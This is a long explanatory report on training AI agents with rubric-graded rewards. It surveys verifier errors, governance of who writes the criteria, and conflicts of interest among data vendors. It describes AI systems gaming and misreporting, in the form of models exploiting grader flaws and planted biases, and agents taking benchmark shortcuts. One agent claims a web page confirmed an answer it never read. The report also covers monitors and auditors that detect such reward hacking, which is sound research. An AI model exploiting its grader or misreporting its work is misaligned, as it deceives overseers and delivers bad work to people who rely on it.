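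In Surge AI's ComplexConstraints run, which involved no tools, Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 writing and planning requests, using the share of criteria met as the reward. On held-out requests, that share rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost matching the 73.9% scored by a Qwen3 model about 60 times larger without this training. These scores aren't comparable with CoreCraft's pass rate, because a response can meet most of its criteria and still fail the task.

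The trained model also improved on two outside tests, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, which tests models on long conversations. But all these figures come from one training run with one random seed, so another run might give a noticeably different gain. There was also no comparison model trained on the same requests with AI-written rubrics, so the results don't show whether the experts were worth their cost.

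Surge AI has a commercial interest in these results. Mercor, another seller of training data, reports a similar pattern. In *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, Robinson (2026) found that GLM-4.7 improved on three other benchmarks after training on Mercor's professional agent tasks.

### Scale AI's enterprise results

Scale AI reports that, in its work for companies, it used rubrics to train Qwen3-4B to analyse legal cases. After training on 51 cases, the model's accuracy at predicting the winner rose from 71.79% to 79.49%, compared with 76.92% for GPT-4.1 without this training. These percentages match 28, 31 and 30 correct answers out of 39, although Scale AI describes a test set of 41 cases. The trained model therefore beat GPT-4.1 by one case, which is far too little to show that it is better. The rubric included the court's decision, so this work did have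 a reference answer.

The company's larger projects also relied on reference answers. In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops*, Chan, Kalmath and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write database queries for an insurer and another to answer questions about contracts for a law firm. The insurer's model reached 46.9% accuracy, against 21.9% for the best untrained model they tested. Because the insurer's data was sensitive, they compared that model only with open models they could run themselves. The law firm's model reached 83.6%, against 79.6% for GPT-5.

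Chan and colleagues trained two models on the same contract questions, only 5% of which had no answer in the contract. The model that learned by imitating GPT-5's answers made something up for 95% of unanswerable test questions, while the one trained with a reward did so for 21%. Training with a reward could also help an agent admit that it couldn't open a licence table, but Chan and colleagues could reward such honesty only because lawyers had already marked which questions had no answer.

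## How training exploits errors in the grader

A judge that wrongly passes a few bad briefs can still measure an agent's success rate fairly well, but training the agent on that judge's verdicts can make such briefs much more common.

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 briefs, and 10 of them share a flaw that the judge always misses. This raises the measured pass rate by at most one percentage point. The flaw can have a much larger effect in training. Suppose GRPO compares eight briefs on a hard task, where seven fail and the eighth passes because the judge misses the flaw. That brief gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38. Training then makes briefs with the flaw more likely, so more groups contain one. Eventually most of the agent's briefs may have the flaw, and the same judge would then pass most of the agent's bad work.

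Reward hacking can start this way without any plan to deceive. The model only has to produce the flaw now and then by accident.

### Which flaw training finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a November paper, predict which flaw a model will exploit first from the number of rewards it earns at the start of training:

rewards per step = responses per step × share with the flaw × false-pass rate for that flaw

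If the model writes 256 responses per step, a flaw that appears in 2% of them and gets past the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. A flaw that appears in 0.5% of them and gets past the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about once. The formula predicts that the model will exploit the more common flaw first, even though the judge catches it at a higher rate.

They tested this by training a small maths model 36 times, with seven different judges. The model exploited a flaw in 12 runs, and each time it started with the flaw that the formula ranked highest. It started with the flaw that had the highest false-pass rate in only six of those runs. All 12 runs used hard problems. On easy problems, many honest answers also pass, so a false pass gets a smaller advantage.

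The researchers had to plant the flaws in the model's earlier training examples. When they didn't, the model produced responses with these flaws only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, and it exploited none of the flaws within 300 training steps. A judge's weakness is therefore harmless in training until the model's responses trigger it often enough.

### Random errors and the J formula

Some errors have no pattern that a model can learn. If a judge misreads one brief in twenty at random, no style of writing makes the misreading more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what such errors do to training. A good run earns an average reward of 1 − false-fail rate, and a bad run earns an average equal to the false-pass rate. The difference between them is

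J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate

With a false-pass rate of 0.20 and a false-fail rate of 0.05, good runs get an average reward of 0.95 and bad runs 0.20. The difference, J, is 0.75, three quarters of what a perfect verifier would give. GRPO then rescales this signal by dividing by the spread of the rewards. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the model improves if J is above zero, learns nothing if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. Their experiments on writing code were consistent with this.

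Models can tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that reached 72.0% on a maths test although the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. But their review also shows the limits of the formula:

- Another model collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was 0.4, which predicts only slower learning.
- False passes do more damage than false fails at the same J. In one coding experiment with J at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false fails. It scored 20.8 with no errors.
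- Slower learning can mean a worse model, because a company stops training when the budget runs out.

The formula also assumes that the verifier is equally likely to pass any piece of bad work. This assumption fails when a model can learn what triggers a false pass.

### Errors the model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in a verifier that otherwise graded arithmetic perfectly. Random errors only delayed learning, as did marking correct answers wrong in a way the model could learn to avoid. For example, when the verifier rejected correct answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese, according to Gupta and Joshi. The switch didn't harm the arithmetic, but it would be a problem in a brief for a sales manager who expects English.

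False passes did much more harm when the model could learn what triggered them. In one version, the verifier accepted any response that contained a certain word. The model started using the word, kept most of its reasoning and stopped improving at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% when trained on a perfect verifier. With a different word, accuracy fell to 0.6%. That word led the model to write computer code with made-up results, and because those responses earned full reward, training didn't move it back towards real calculation.

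A collapse can happen even if the false-pass rate starts very low. If a verifier passes 1% of bad responses and never fails a good one, J is 0.99. Once the model triggers the error in every response, the false-pass rate is 100% and J is zero. A high J before training therefore doesn't guarantee a good result.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that simulated monitors with random errors suppressed reward hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The model could learn the real monitors' errors.

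### When the verifier misreads the rubric

The experiments above used answers that a program could check. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied open-ended medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Scale AI, May 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO, with rewards from either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in the reward, then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

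Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training verifier had just started to credit. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel judges rejected it, so the figures probably understate the verifier's errors. The last row of the table shows how the panel's rating of overall quality changed when the judges did not use the rubric.

| | Medicine, weak verifier | Medicine, strong verifier | Science, weak verifier | Science, strong verifier |
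|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's answers | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Wrong share of new credits | 39% → 65% | 15–21% | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |
| Change in overall quality, on a scale of 1 to 7 | −2.26 | −0.95 | −1.65 | −0.31 |

Under the weak verifier, the wrong share rose during training. By the end, the panel judged that about two thirds of the medical model's apparent new gains were not real. Under the strong verifier, the share did not trend upward. Two larger models trained on the weak medical verifier followed the same pattern as the small one, so using a more capable model didn't solve the problem.

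Results on HealthBench, an outside test, supported the same conclusion. The model trained with the weak medical verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. The model trained with the strong verifier kept improving until the end of training.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of them, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of the criterion. For example, a brief that mentioned one of two open support cases would get credit for mentioning both. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In 29%, it accepted a related but different point. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the three causes occurred in almost the same proportions for both.

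The paper also reports 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives for the weak verifier in medicine. These figures and the 82.9% agreement add up to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts. They can't be used in the J formula, which takes false positives as a share of the bad work and false negatives as a share of the good work.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A verifier can apply every criterion correctly and still reward bad work. In the run with the strong verifier, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when it judged by the rubric. On 78.4% of questions, however, the same panel preferred the answers from before training when it judged without the rubric. It rated the trained model's answers about one point higher for completeness on the seven-point scale, but lower for accuracy (−0.85), relevance (−1.10) and conciseness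 (−2.91).

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and under 9% rewarded it for being correct or for avoiding something. The share of "include this" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. The answers also grew longer and contained more false claims.

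A rubric for the customer brief could fail in the same way. A sales manager can quickly list what a brief should contain but would struggle to list every way it could mislead. An agent trained on a list of required contents might write ten pages that cover every item but make the most important complaint hard to find.

The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, because the researchers didn't retrain the model with a more balanced rubric. They also ran each setting only once. Judges without a rubric have their own biases, so their preference doesn't prove that the answers got worse. Scores on HealthBench, whose criteria come from doctors, improved under the strong verifier. But about three quarters of its weight also rewards what an answer includes, so it would miss much of the same damage.

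The two causes need different remedies. A better verifier reduces misreadings, but it can't enforce a criterion that nobody wrote.

### Planted biases and an automated auditor

In ordinary training, researchers don't know in advance which biases a judge has or when a model will start to exploit them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore added a known bias to each run. The reward was a rubric score from 0 to 1, plus a bonus of 0.5 if a second judge found a chosen feature, which was either certain words, a friendly tone, self-praise or a fixed layout. Because the score and the bonus were separate, the researchers could see when the model began to earn the bonus without doing better work.

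Qwen3-4B exploited the grader's bias in six of eight training combinations, which covered instruction-following tasks and health questions. The exploitation started between step 68 and step 478. In the other two combinations, the rewarded feature was rare in that kind of response, and the model might have exploited the bias with longer training.

The model exploited a bias in the grader sooner when the feature the grader favored often appeared in good work. In the health runs, a friendly tone was about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and exploitation began at step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and exploitation didn't begin until step 460. This makes early exploitation hard to spot, since a feature that often appears in good work looks harmless.

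The damage could outweigh the benefit of training. Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

Wang and colleagues then gave the training logs to an AI auditor, which saw the tasks, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the bonus. The auditor compared early responses with late ones to find a feature that had spread, then searched the steps in between for the point where it began to spread rapidly. The best version of the auditor detected the exploitation in all six runs and estimated its start to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which judged sampled steps one at a time, each missed it in three of the six runs. A friendly closing line looks normal in a single response, so a monitor has to compare early and late responses to detect that every response now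 has one.

The researchers tested the auditor only on runs in which the model had exploited the bias, so its false alarm rate is unknown. They could have begun to measure this rate with the two runs without exploitation.

### Evidence from agents that use tools

Gupta and Joshi searched the literature up to September 2026 and found no study of how verifier errors affect the training of tool-using agents. The evidence comes from tests of already trained models, which show that agents exploit graders but not how they learned to do so.

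Rates of exploitation vary widely between tests. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 13 frontier models exploited the scripts that graded their tool use at rates from 0% to 22.3%. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, and agents took them in 57% of runs. Adding a rule about validation to the prompt lowered the rate only slightly, from 60% to 54%.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, Scale AI, September 2026) looked for "unearned passes", runs that passed a benchmark without showing the ability it was meant to test. AI judges read 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. They treated each pass as legitimate unless they found evidence against it, and a second judge challenged every verdict. A run counted as a violation only if the trace showed that the agent had knowingly exploited the test or misrepresented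 its work to gain the pass.

On SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it was 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Most violations involved finding the reference solution, which the benchmark had accidentally made accessible. The lower rates may mean that newer models behave better, but Luo and colleagues caution that they may also have had less access to the solutions.

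MCP Atlas, a test of tool use, is closer to enterprise work. Between 0.5% and 5.4% of its passes were unearned, depending on the model, and in most of those the judges found too little evidence to call the agent's behaviour deliberate. In one run, a web page returned only its opening words. The agent claimed that the article confirmed its answer, added a location it had not read anywhere, and passed. An agent that couldn't open the licence table might similarly report a usage figure it had never read.

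These rates are low, but training on such a verifier would reinforce exactly those few runs.

### What carries over to enterprise work

The percentages from the medical and science experiments probably don't apply to the customer brief. Those experiments trained small models to write text, and a model had to judge every criterion. For the brief, a program can check the licence figure and the changed records, which removes many chances for misreading. But an agent with tools has more to exploit than a model that only writes answers. It can report actions it didn't take, and it may be able to reach the grader's files.

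The problem of omissions seems likely to carry over to business documents, because their rubrics also consist largely of things to include. But training on an imperfect rubric can still be useful. Surge AI's CoreCraft agent improved on three outside benchmarks after training on rubric scores, which it could not have done by learning only the quirks of one judge.

### Defences

A stronger verifier is the defence with the best evidence. Besides Mahmoud and colleagues' results, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the model worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But higher accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't always improve training much. Another verifier was far more accurate than the rule-based check it replaced, yet training with it added only 0.8 points. For agent work, it often makes more sense to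 have a program check a criterion than to use a better judge.

Developers can also repair a judge's known weaknesses, but the model may find others. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one flaw with a rule, and the model exploited a different one every time. In another study from the review, retraining a judge on known triggers cut the average number of false passes during training from 655 to 42. A new search still found triggers that the repaired judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

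Negative criteria, which the medical rubrics lacked, take away reward for things the work should not contain. A rubric for the brief could penalise unsupported figures, repetition and length beyond two pages. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) applies the idea to tool calls. A program scores each step −1 if it matches a known trick, such as repeating a command for no reason, and 0 otherwise. The score is never positive, so it gives the agent no incentive to do things just for show. However, the list covers only tricks that somebody has already seen, and Mahmoud and colleagues leave to future work whether negative criteria would have prevented the decline they found.

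A held-out judge, whose scores are never used in the reward, can reveal when the training score no longer reflects the quality of the work. It should come from a different model family and should sometimes grade without the rubric, because a judge that uses the rubric can't detect problems the rubric omits. This safeguard is incomplete, since judges from different companies made many of the same errors in Kohli's panel, and Gupta and Joshi describe a model whose outputs also fooled the held-out judge. A company therefore still needs experts to read a sample of the work. It should also avoid choosing every new version of the model by the held-out score, or it will select for that judge's errors too.

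Updating the rubric lets a company add criteria for problems that appear only after training has begun. Updates are safest between rounds, for the same reason that Reward Engine freezes its checks while an agent improves. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes tuning the rubric's wording on a small set of runs whose true outcomes are known, so that the judge is less likely to credit failed work because it is described fluently. A company could do this with briefs that managers have checked against the records.

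Early stopping limits the damage if the developers can tell when to stop. They can't rely on the training reward, which rose almost to the end under the weak verifiers. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But the panel's score came from the same rubric, so the signal would not reveal problems the rubric leaves out.

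Developers can also use Lyu and colleagues' formula before training to predict which flaw the model will exploit first. The formula requires about 4,000 sampled responses, roughly 5% of what one of their training runs produces, and a test of how often the judge accepts each flaw. It works only for flaws that someone has thought to list, and it doesn't predict which flaws the model will exploit later. In several runs, the model later switched to a flaw that the judge accepted more often.

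Auditing traces is the most promising way to find exploits that nobody predicted. Wang and colleagues' auditor cost about five cents per training log, so a company could afford to run it often and have a person check each alarm. After finding an exploit, the company has to repair the task or the verifier and test the repair. Luo and colleagues first replay the recorded exploit, then let agents attempt the repaired task from scratch and audit any new passes. In one case, the repair blocked the replayed exploit, but a copy of the protected material remained elsewhere, and an agent read it in one of seven fresh attempts. Luo and colleagues have used this procedure on only three tasks, and each task takes a good deal of work.

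## Who writes the criteria and what influence that gives

Repairing a verifier means deciding what it should reward. A company can use the same verifier to train its agent, hold back bad work, monitor the agent and choose its next model, so whoever writes the criteria influences all of these.

### One criterion in four places

Mercor, the seller of training data, recommends this reuse. Lei (2026), in *Agent Eval Systems*, describes the company's system, in which verifiers explain every score they give. One of Lei's examples is a brief for an executive meeting with a large customer. Suppose one criterion for such a brief is that it explains what the customer is unhappy about. In Lei's system, this criterion could act at four points:

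1. Before delivery, the company can make the criterion blocking. A brief that scores below the threshold goes back to the agent with the explanation, and the manager receives it only after a revision passes.
2. After delivery, the verifier scores the finished briefs, and the company tracks the scores alongside cost and speed. It can turn a failed run into a test for later versions.
3. When a new model comes out, the company runs it on the same tests and compares its scores with the current model's.
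4. To improve the agent, a second agent reads the traces, scores and explanations, then rewrites the first agent's prompts and other instructions. The company keeps the new version if it scores higher on separate tests at an acceptable cost and speed.

The fourth step changes the agent's instructions but not the model. A developer could also use the score as a GRPO reward, and the criterion would then influence how the model is trained.

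Lei is describing a product that Mercor sells, and supports it with arguments rather than test results. Reusing a verifier lets a company fix a criterion once for every use, but it also repeats any mistake in every use. If the verifier gives full marks to a brief that only mentions "some frustrations", that brief gets delivered, the production scores look good, the vaguest model ranks first in the comparison, and the second agent has no reason to ask for more detail. A manager might take the good results at all four points as independent confirmation, although they all come from the same faulty check. Lei acknowledges that agents can exploit weak verifiers.

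### Changing one weight

Suppose the software company tests two models on customer briefs and gets these average scores:

| Criterion | Weight | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figures match the records | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The brief proposes something to sell | 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The brief explains what the customer is unhappy about | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Model X has a weighted average of 0.82 and Model Y has 0.78, so the company buys X. If the head of support persuades the company to raise the weight on the last criterion from 1 to 2, X drops to 0.77, Y rises to 0.80, and the company buys Y. The two models tie at a weight of 1.5.

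The same change reverses what training reinforces. If two runs by one agent had the scores in the table, GRPO would reinforce the first under the original weights, and the agent would gradually learn to pitch more products. Under the new weights, GRPO would reinforce the second run, and the agent would gradually learn to report more complaints.

A threshold can have a similar effect. If the company keeps the original weights and requires an average of at least 0.80, only X qualifies. With a threshold of 0.75, both qualify, and the company might choose Y because it costs less.

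Lei's verifiers also have an activation condition, which determines whether a criterion applies to a run. The average excludes inactive criteria. If the complaints criterion applies only when the manager's request mentions complaints, X scores 0.90 and Y scores 0.75 on every brief where the request doesn't mention them. An engineer who writes that condition could determine which of the two is bought without changing any weights.

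Both models report the figures equally well, so the choice between them depends on what the company wants its briefs to do. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (February 2026), El Filali and Bedar argue that an organisation uses evaluation to enforce its expectations of an AI system, by turning them into measurable conditions and linking those to decisions such as whether to deploy the system, withdraw a change or call in a person. They conclude that engineers shouldn't be the only owners of evaluation. The paper has no experiments, but the example supports its argument, though it also shows that a weight can enforce a preference nobody in the company has discussed.

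### Who decides

Six groups have a say in the criteria:

| Who | Can set | Can veto | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers at the company using the agent | The purpose of the work, company policy and the threshold for delivery | A purchase or a piece of work | How the developer trained the model |
| Experts who write rubrics | Criteria, weights and examples of good work | A draft rubric, if someone asks them to review it | What the buyer does with the rubric |
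| Evaluation companies | Test tasks, the harness, the judge and the timing of changes | A model's place in their ranking | Each buyer's private records |
| AI developers | Training data and rules for the model's behaviour | A use of the model, for all customers at once | Whether a brief helped, unless the customer tells them |
| Platform providers | Default criteria and the tools for changing them | Checks that their platform doesn't support | Data that stays on the customer's own systems |
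| Public authorities | Legal duties and penalties | Unlawful uses | The model's true abilities and how satisfied its users are |

Managers have less influence than this table suggests, because most will start from criteria someone else drafted. In Lei's system, every agent inherits a set of base verifiers, including one for efficient tool use. A manager who never reviews these defaults accepts the preference for efficiency even on work where one more lookup would have caught the 92% figure.

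Experts have less control over the criteria than their title suggests. *Verifier engineering is the moat*, an article from the data vendor Pareto, reports that about 70% of experts get the rubric weights wrong on their first attempts. One rubric gave six of its ten points for files, logistics and formatting. Pareto presumably decided what counted as wrong, so its reviewers can have as much influence over the final weights as the expert does.

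AI developers can overrule a customer's rubric by training the model to refuse certain kinds of request. Public authorities can overrule everyone, but they have the least direct evidence. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that regulators act on published scores, incident reports and news coverage because they can't directly observe a model's capabilities or its users' satisfaction.

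### Workers and customers rarely write criteria

The table leaves out the people the agent's work affects. In the example, they include the support staff who handle the complaints and the customer whose emails the agent reads. Nobody asks the customer for criteria, though it might want one against recommending licences it doesn't need.

Evidence from other fields suggests that this is common. *When Youth Enter The Chat* (2026), a study that involved young people in checking AI measures of student talk, notes that young people's views are especially rare at the checking stage. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to help screen reports of child abuse and neglect. The county commissioned an ethical review and two evaluations over four years. Yet no official document mentions the concerns that researchers had recorded in workshops with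 affected families, even as suggestions the county considered and rejected.

The same example shows that people close to the work can improve on an algorithm's selections. According to an independent analysis cited in the paper, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the rate of reports selected for investigation. Staff reduced the gap to 9% by looking at the whole case and allowing for the tool's limits. The tool predicts risk and isn't an agent, but a rubric that rewarded agreement with its score would have penalised those corrections.

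Consultation often has little effect because its results end up in a report. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes turning people's concerns into tests that developers rerun on every new version. A company could do this with little effort by letting any employee submit a bad brief as a test case. Support staff would still need a say in how much each test counts, because a test with almost no weight in the score won't change which model the company buys.

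### Do criteria really shape models and purchases?

The best statistical evidence comes from public rankings of chatbots. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied 422 models on LM Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. In their mathematical model, developers gain more from improving in a category when the evaluator gives it more weight. The data are consistent with this. Developers improved by an extra 4.8 points in a category for every additional 10 points they trailed the leader.

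Raman and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the ranking caused the improvement. A developer with a weak coding model would want to fix it even without the ranking, and weaknesses may be easier to fix than strengths are to extend. Raman and colleagues also compared the ranking with usage on OpenRouter and found that models within 150 points of the leader accounted for 70% of the text processed. Buyers may have followed the ranking or noticed for themselves which models were good.

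Individual cases give more direct evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in LM Arena that was optimised for conversational style and differed substantially from the model it released. The ranking clearly shaped the version Meta entered, and anyone who chose Llama 4 for its rank got a different model. In a June 2026 post listed on the site Backlist, Mercor reported that training on its own benchmark, APEX-Agents, had raised an open model's pass rate from 5% to 25%.

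Companies that buy or build AI products seem to treat public scores with more caution. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the US who worked in research, product development or public policy for *More than Marketing?*. The interviews suggest that a low public score could stop a model from being deployed, but a high score didn't guarantee that anyone would use it. One participant called a very poor result a "hammer blow" to a project, while another had never seen a team decide on a launch because of a benchmark. Many participants were building tests for their own uses. The sample is small, and the interviews date from September 2024.

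A company's own criteria probably have more influence than a public ranking, because the company can tie them directly to delivery. But none of these studies traces a criterion through to an enterprise purchase, so the size of that influence is unknown.

### Ranking models and selling the training data

APEX-Agents tests agents on tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* presents the benchmark's ranking and, on the same page, offers to license more than 50,000 tasks built by the same network of experts. Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI* states that the top five AI labs use the company's services, so Mercor very likely ranks its own customers.

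A company that sells training data and also ranks models benefits if its ranking shows models failing at work for which it sells data. It benefits again if customers who buy the data then rise in the ranking. Neither requires anyone to falsify a score. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that the most likely way to influence a benchmark is to choose which tasks go into it and when to retire them. No evidence suggests that Mercor has done this to favour a customer. Like Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI sell training data and publish benchmarks.

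The ranking's owner can also change what counts as good work. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, September 2026) announced that the benchmark no longer rewards noncommittal answers. The change is sensible if agents were earning credit for hedging. Whether it helps a company depends on the definition of "noncommittal", which should not cover a brief in which the agent admits a real gap in its data.

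Such a ranking can be hard to check. Mercor describes the entire APEX-Agents dataset as open, but also says that the full task set stays private so that developers can't train on it. Small differences in rank also don't mean much. On one version of Mercor's list, Sonnet 5.5 is second with 75.5% and Opus 5.5 is third with 73.5%, each with a margin of error of nearly 5 points. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found more than one model in the top group on 12 of the 14 benchmarks it examined.

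Developers can have an undisclosed role too. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), only a verbal agreement prevented OpenAI from training on the test. The secrecy left outsiders unable to judge whether the score was inflated.

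*IBIB* (2026) is a better example of disclosure. Its researchers work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to companies, and they rank eleven systems from other firms, including competitors. They state the conflict of interest, list the study's cost and acknowledge that readers can't check results from a private test set, but a buyer should still not rely on the study alone.

### Who owns the rubrics and traces

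A customer that owns its criteria can take them to another builder. In *Plato's Cave of AI Agent Evals*, Haldar imagines a client and a builder who never speak. The client writes a set of test cases, the builder makes an agent that passes them, and the client changes the agent's behaviour only by changing the tests. The client could give the same tests to another builder the next day. Haldar presents this arrangement as an idealization, since test cases can't capture every detail of a business.

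If the vendor owns the tests, the client has to start again. Lei says companies can adapt Mercor's tasks, weights and verifiers to outside formats, which solves the technical problem, but the client also needs the legal right to take them. Pareto, by contrast, calls the work of building verifiers "non-transferable" and a lasting advantage for the firm that does it.

Ownership also determines who may train on the material. The licence for the public APEX-Agents tasks forbids training on them, while Mercor sells other tasks for that purpose. A company that pays a vendor to write rubrics should therefore settle at least these points in the contract:

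- who owns the criteria, weights, test cases and past verdicts
- whether the vendor may reuse them for other clients, including competitors
- whether anyone may train a model on the traces, which may contain customers' emails
- what the vendor must hand over or delete when the contract ends

When a company keeps the traces private, the vendor has less evidence from real use. Lei points out that this makes it harder to diagnose failures and build realistic tests. The company can share a small sample with the customers' details removed, though this may also remove the details that caused a failure.

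### What limits this influence

Criteria are much easier to copy than the test cases, the experts' labels and the record of which checks failed. A competitor that sees the rubric for the customer brief could write a similar one in an afternoon. Good experts are also expensive. Esposito and Zhang found that professionals on the hardest quarter of evaluation tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than those on the easiest quarter. Their data come from micro1, which supplies such experts and has an interest in showing that they are scarce.

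Customers can also switch models, and this has become easier. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the first and tenth models on LM Arena shrank by 53%, according to Raman and colleagues. This reduces any single developer's influence, but it may increase the influence of whoever writes the criteria. When two models are only a few points apart, as in the example above, a small change in the criteria's weights is enough to reverse their order.

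Business outcomes expose some bad criteria. If the agent's briefs cause several managers to offer licences that customers don't need, someone will complain. A smaller fault in the criteria could go unnoticed for years because its effect on renewals is hard to measure.

The law also sets limits, but mostly on decisions about individuals, and several important duties haven't started yet. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols, but El Filali and Bedar note that it doesn't define what those should contain. National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit, to 2 December 2027. Transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. The US has no comprehensive federal AI law,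 but Colorado and California have rules on automated decisions about areas such as jobs, housing and loans that take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, Colorado will require an explanation after an unfavourable decision and a way to correct wrong personal data. California will require, with some exceptions, either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that Colorado's detailed rules were still proposals in October and that enforcement was suspended after a lawsuit by xAI. In September, California's governor also signed a law that stops employers from disciplining or dismissing staff on the basis of AI alone, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). A customer brief would normally fall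 outside the rules on automated decisions, so the company is largely free to choose its own criteria.

### Remedies

Publishing the criteria lets employees and customers object to them, but developers may train on whatever becomes public. Esposito and Zhang recommend publishing the procedures, such as who wrote the tasks and how they were checked, while keeping the current test items secret. Their mathematical model assumes that this works and doesn't test it. In Dave and colleagues' simulation of a market with six AI providers and 51 consumer groups, keeping the test items and weights secret narrowed the gap between scores and consumer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulation is highly simplified, and they use it only to suggest hypotheses. For the customer brief, a reasonable compromise is to show staff the criteria and weights but keep the test cases from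 the vendor.

A score can rise because the grading standard changed, so a company should record every change to its rubric and score a few old runs under both versions. For example, Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* records that, for a legal benchmark adopted from other firms, Mercor used one harness for all models and replaced one of the three judges. El Filali and Bedar would go further and treat thresholds and grading rules as evidence for auditors.

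Appeals mainly fix cases where good work was failed, because a salesperson whose useful brief keeps getting blocked has a reason to complain. When a bad brief passes, the person it harms may never find out, so a company also has to check a random sample of the briefs that passed.

Independent audits can find problems that neither side wants to report, as long as the auditor's income doesn't depend on the result. Dave and colleagues cite proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluators, covering access to the model, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside. California adopted two laws on AI audits in September. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up a register of auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the laws cover. Those audits check compliance with state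 law, so they won't show a sales manager whether a rubric gives complaints enough weight. A software trade association opposed both laws because it feared a separate Californian standard, while OpenAI supported them.

Separating the grader from the seller is the most direct remedy for a conflict of interest, but a separate evaluator would have to learn the business from scratch and could still favour whoever pays it. It might also lose an advantage that Lei claims for Mercor, which is that working for both AI labs and companies helps it build better verifiers. This may well be true. The company can get much of the benefit of separation by letting the vendor build the verifier and keeping the final test for itself. For example, its own managers could check 50 briefs against the records, never show them to the vendor, and use them only when deciding whether to buy, renew or switch.
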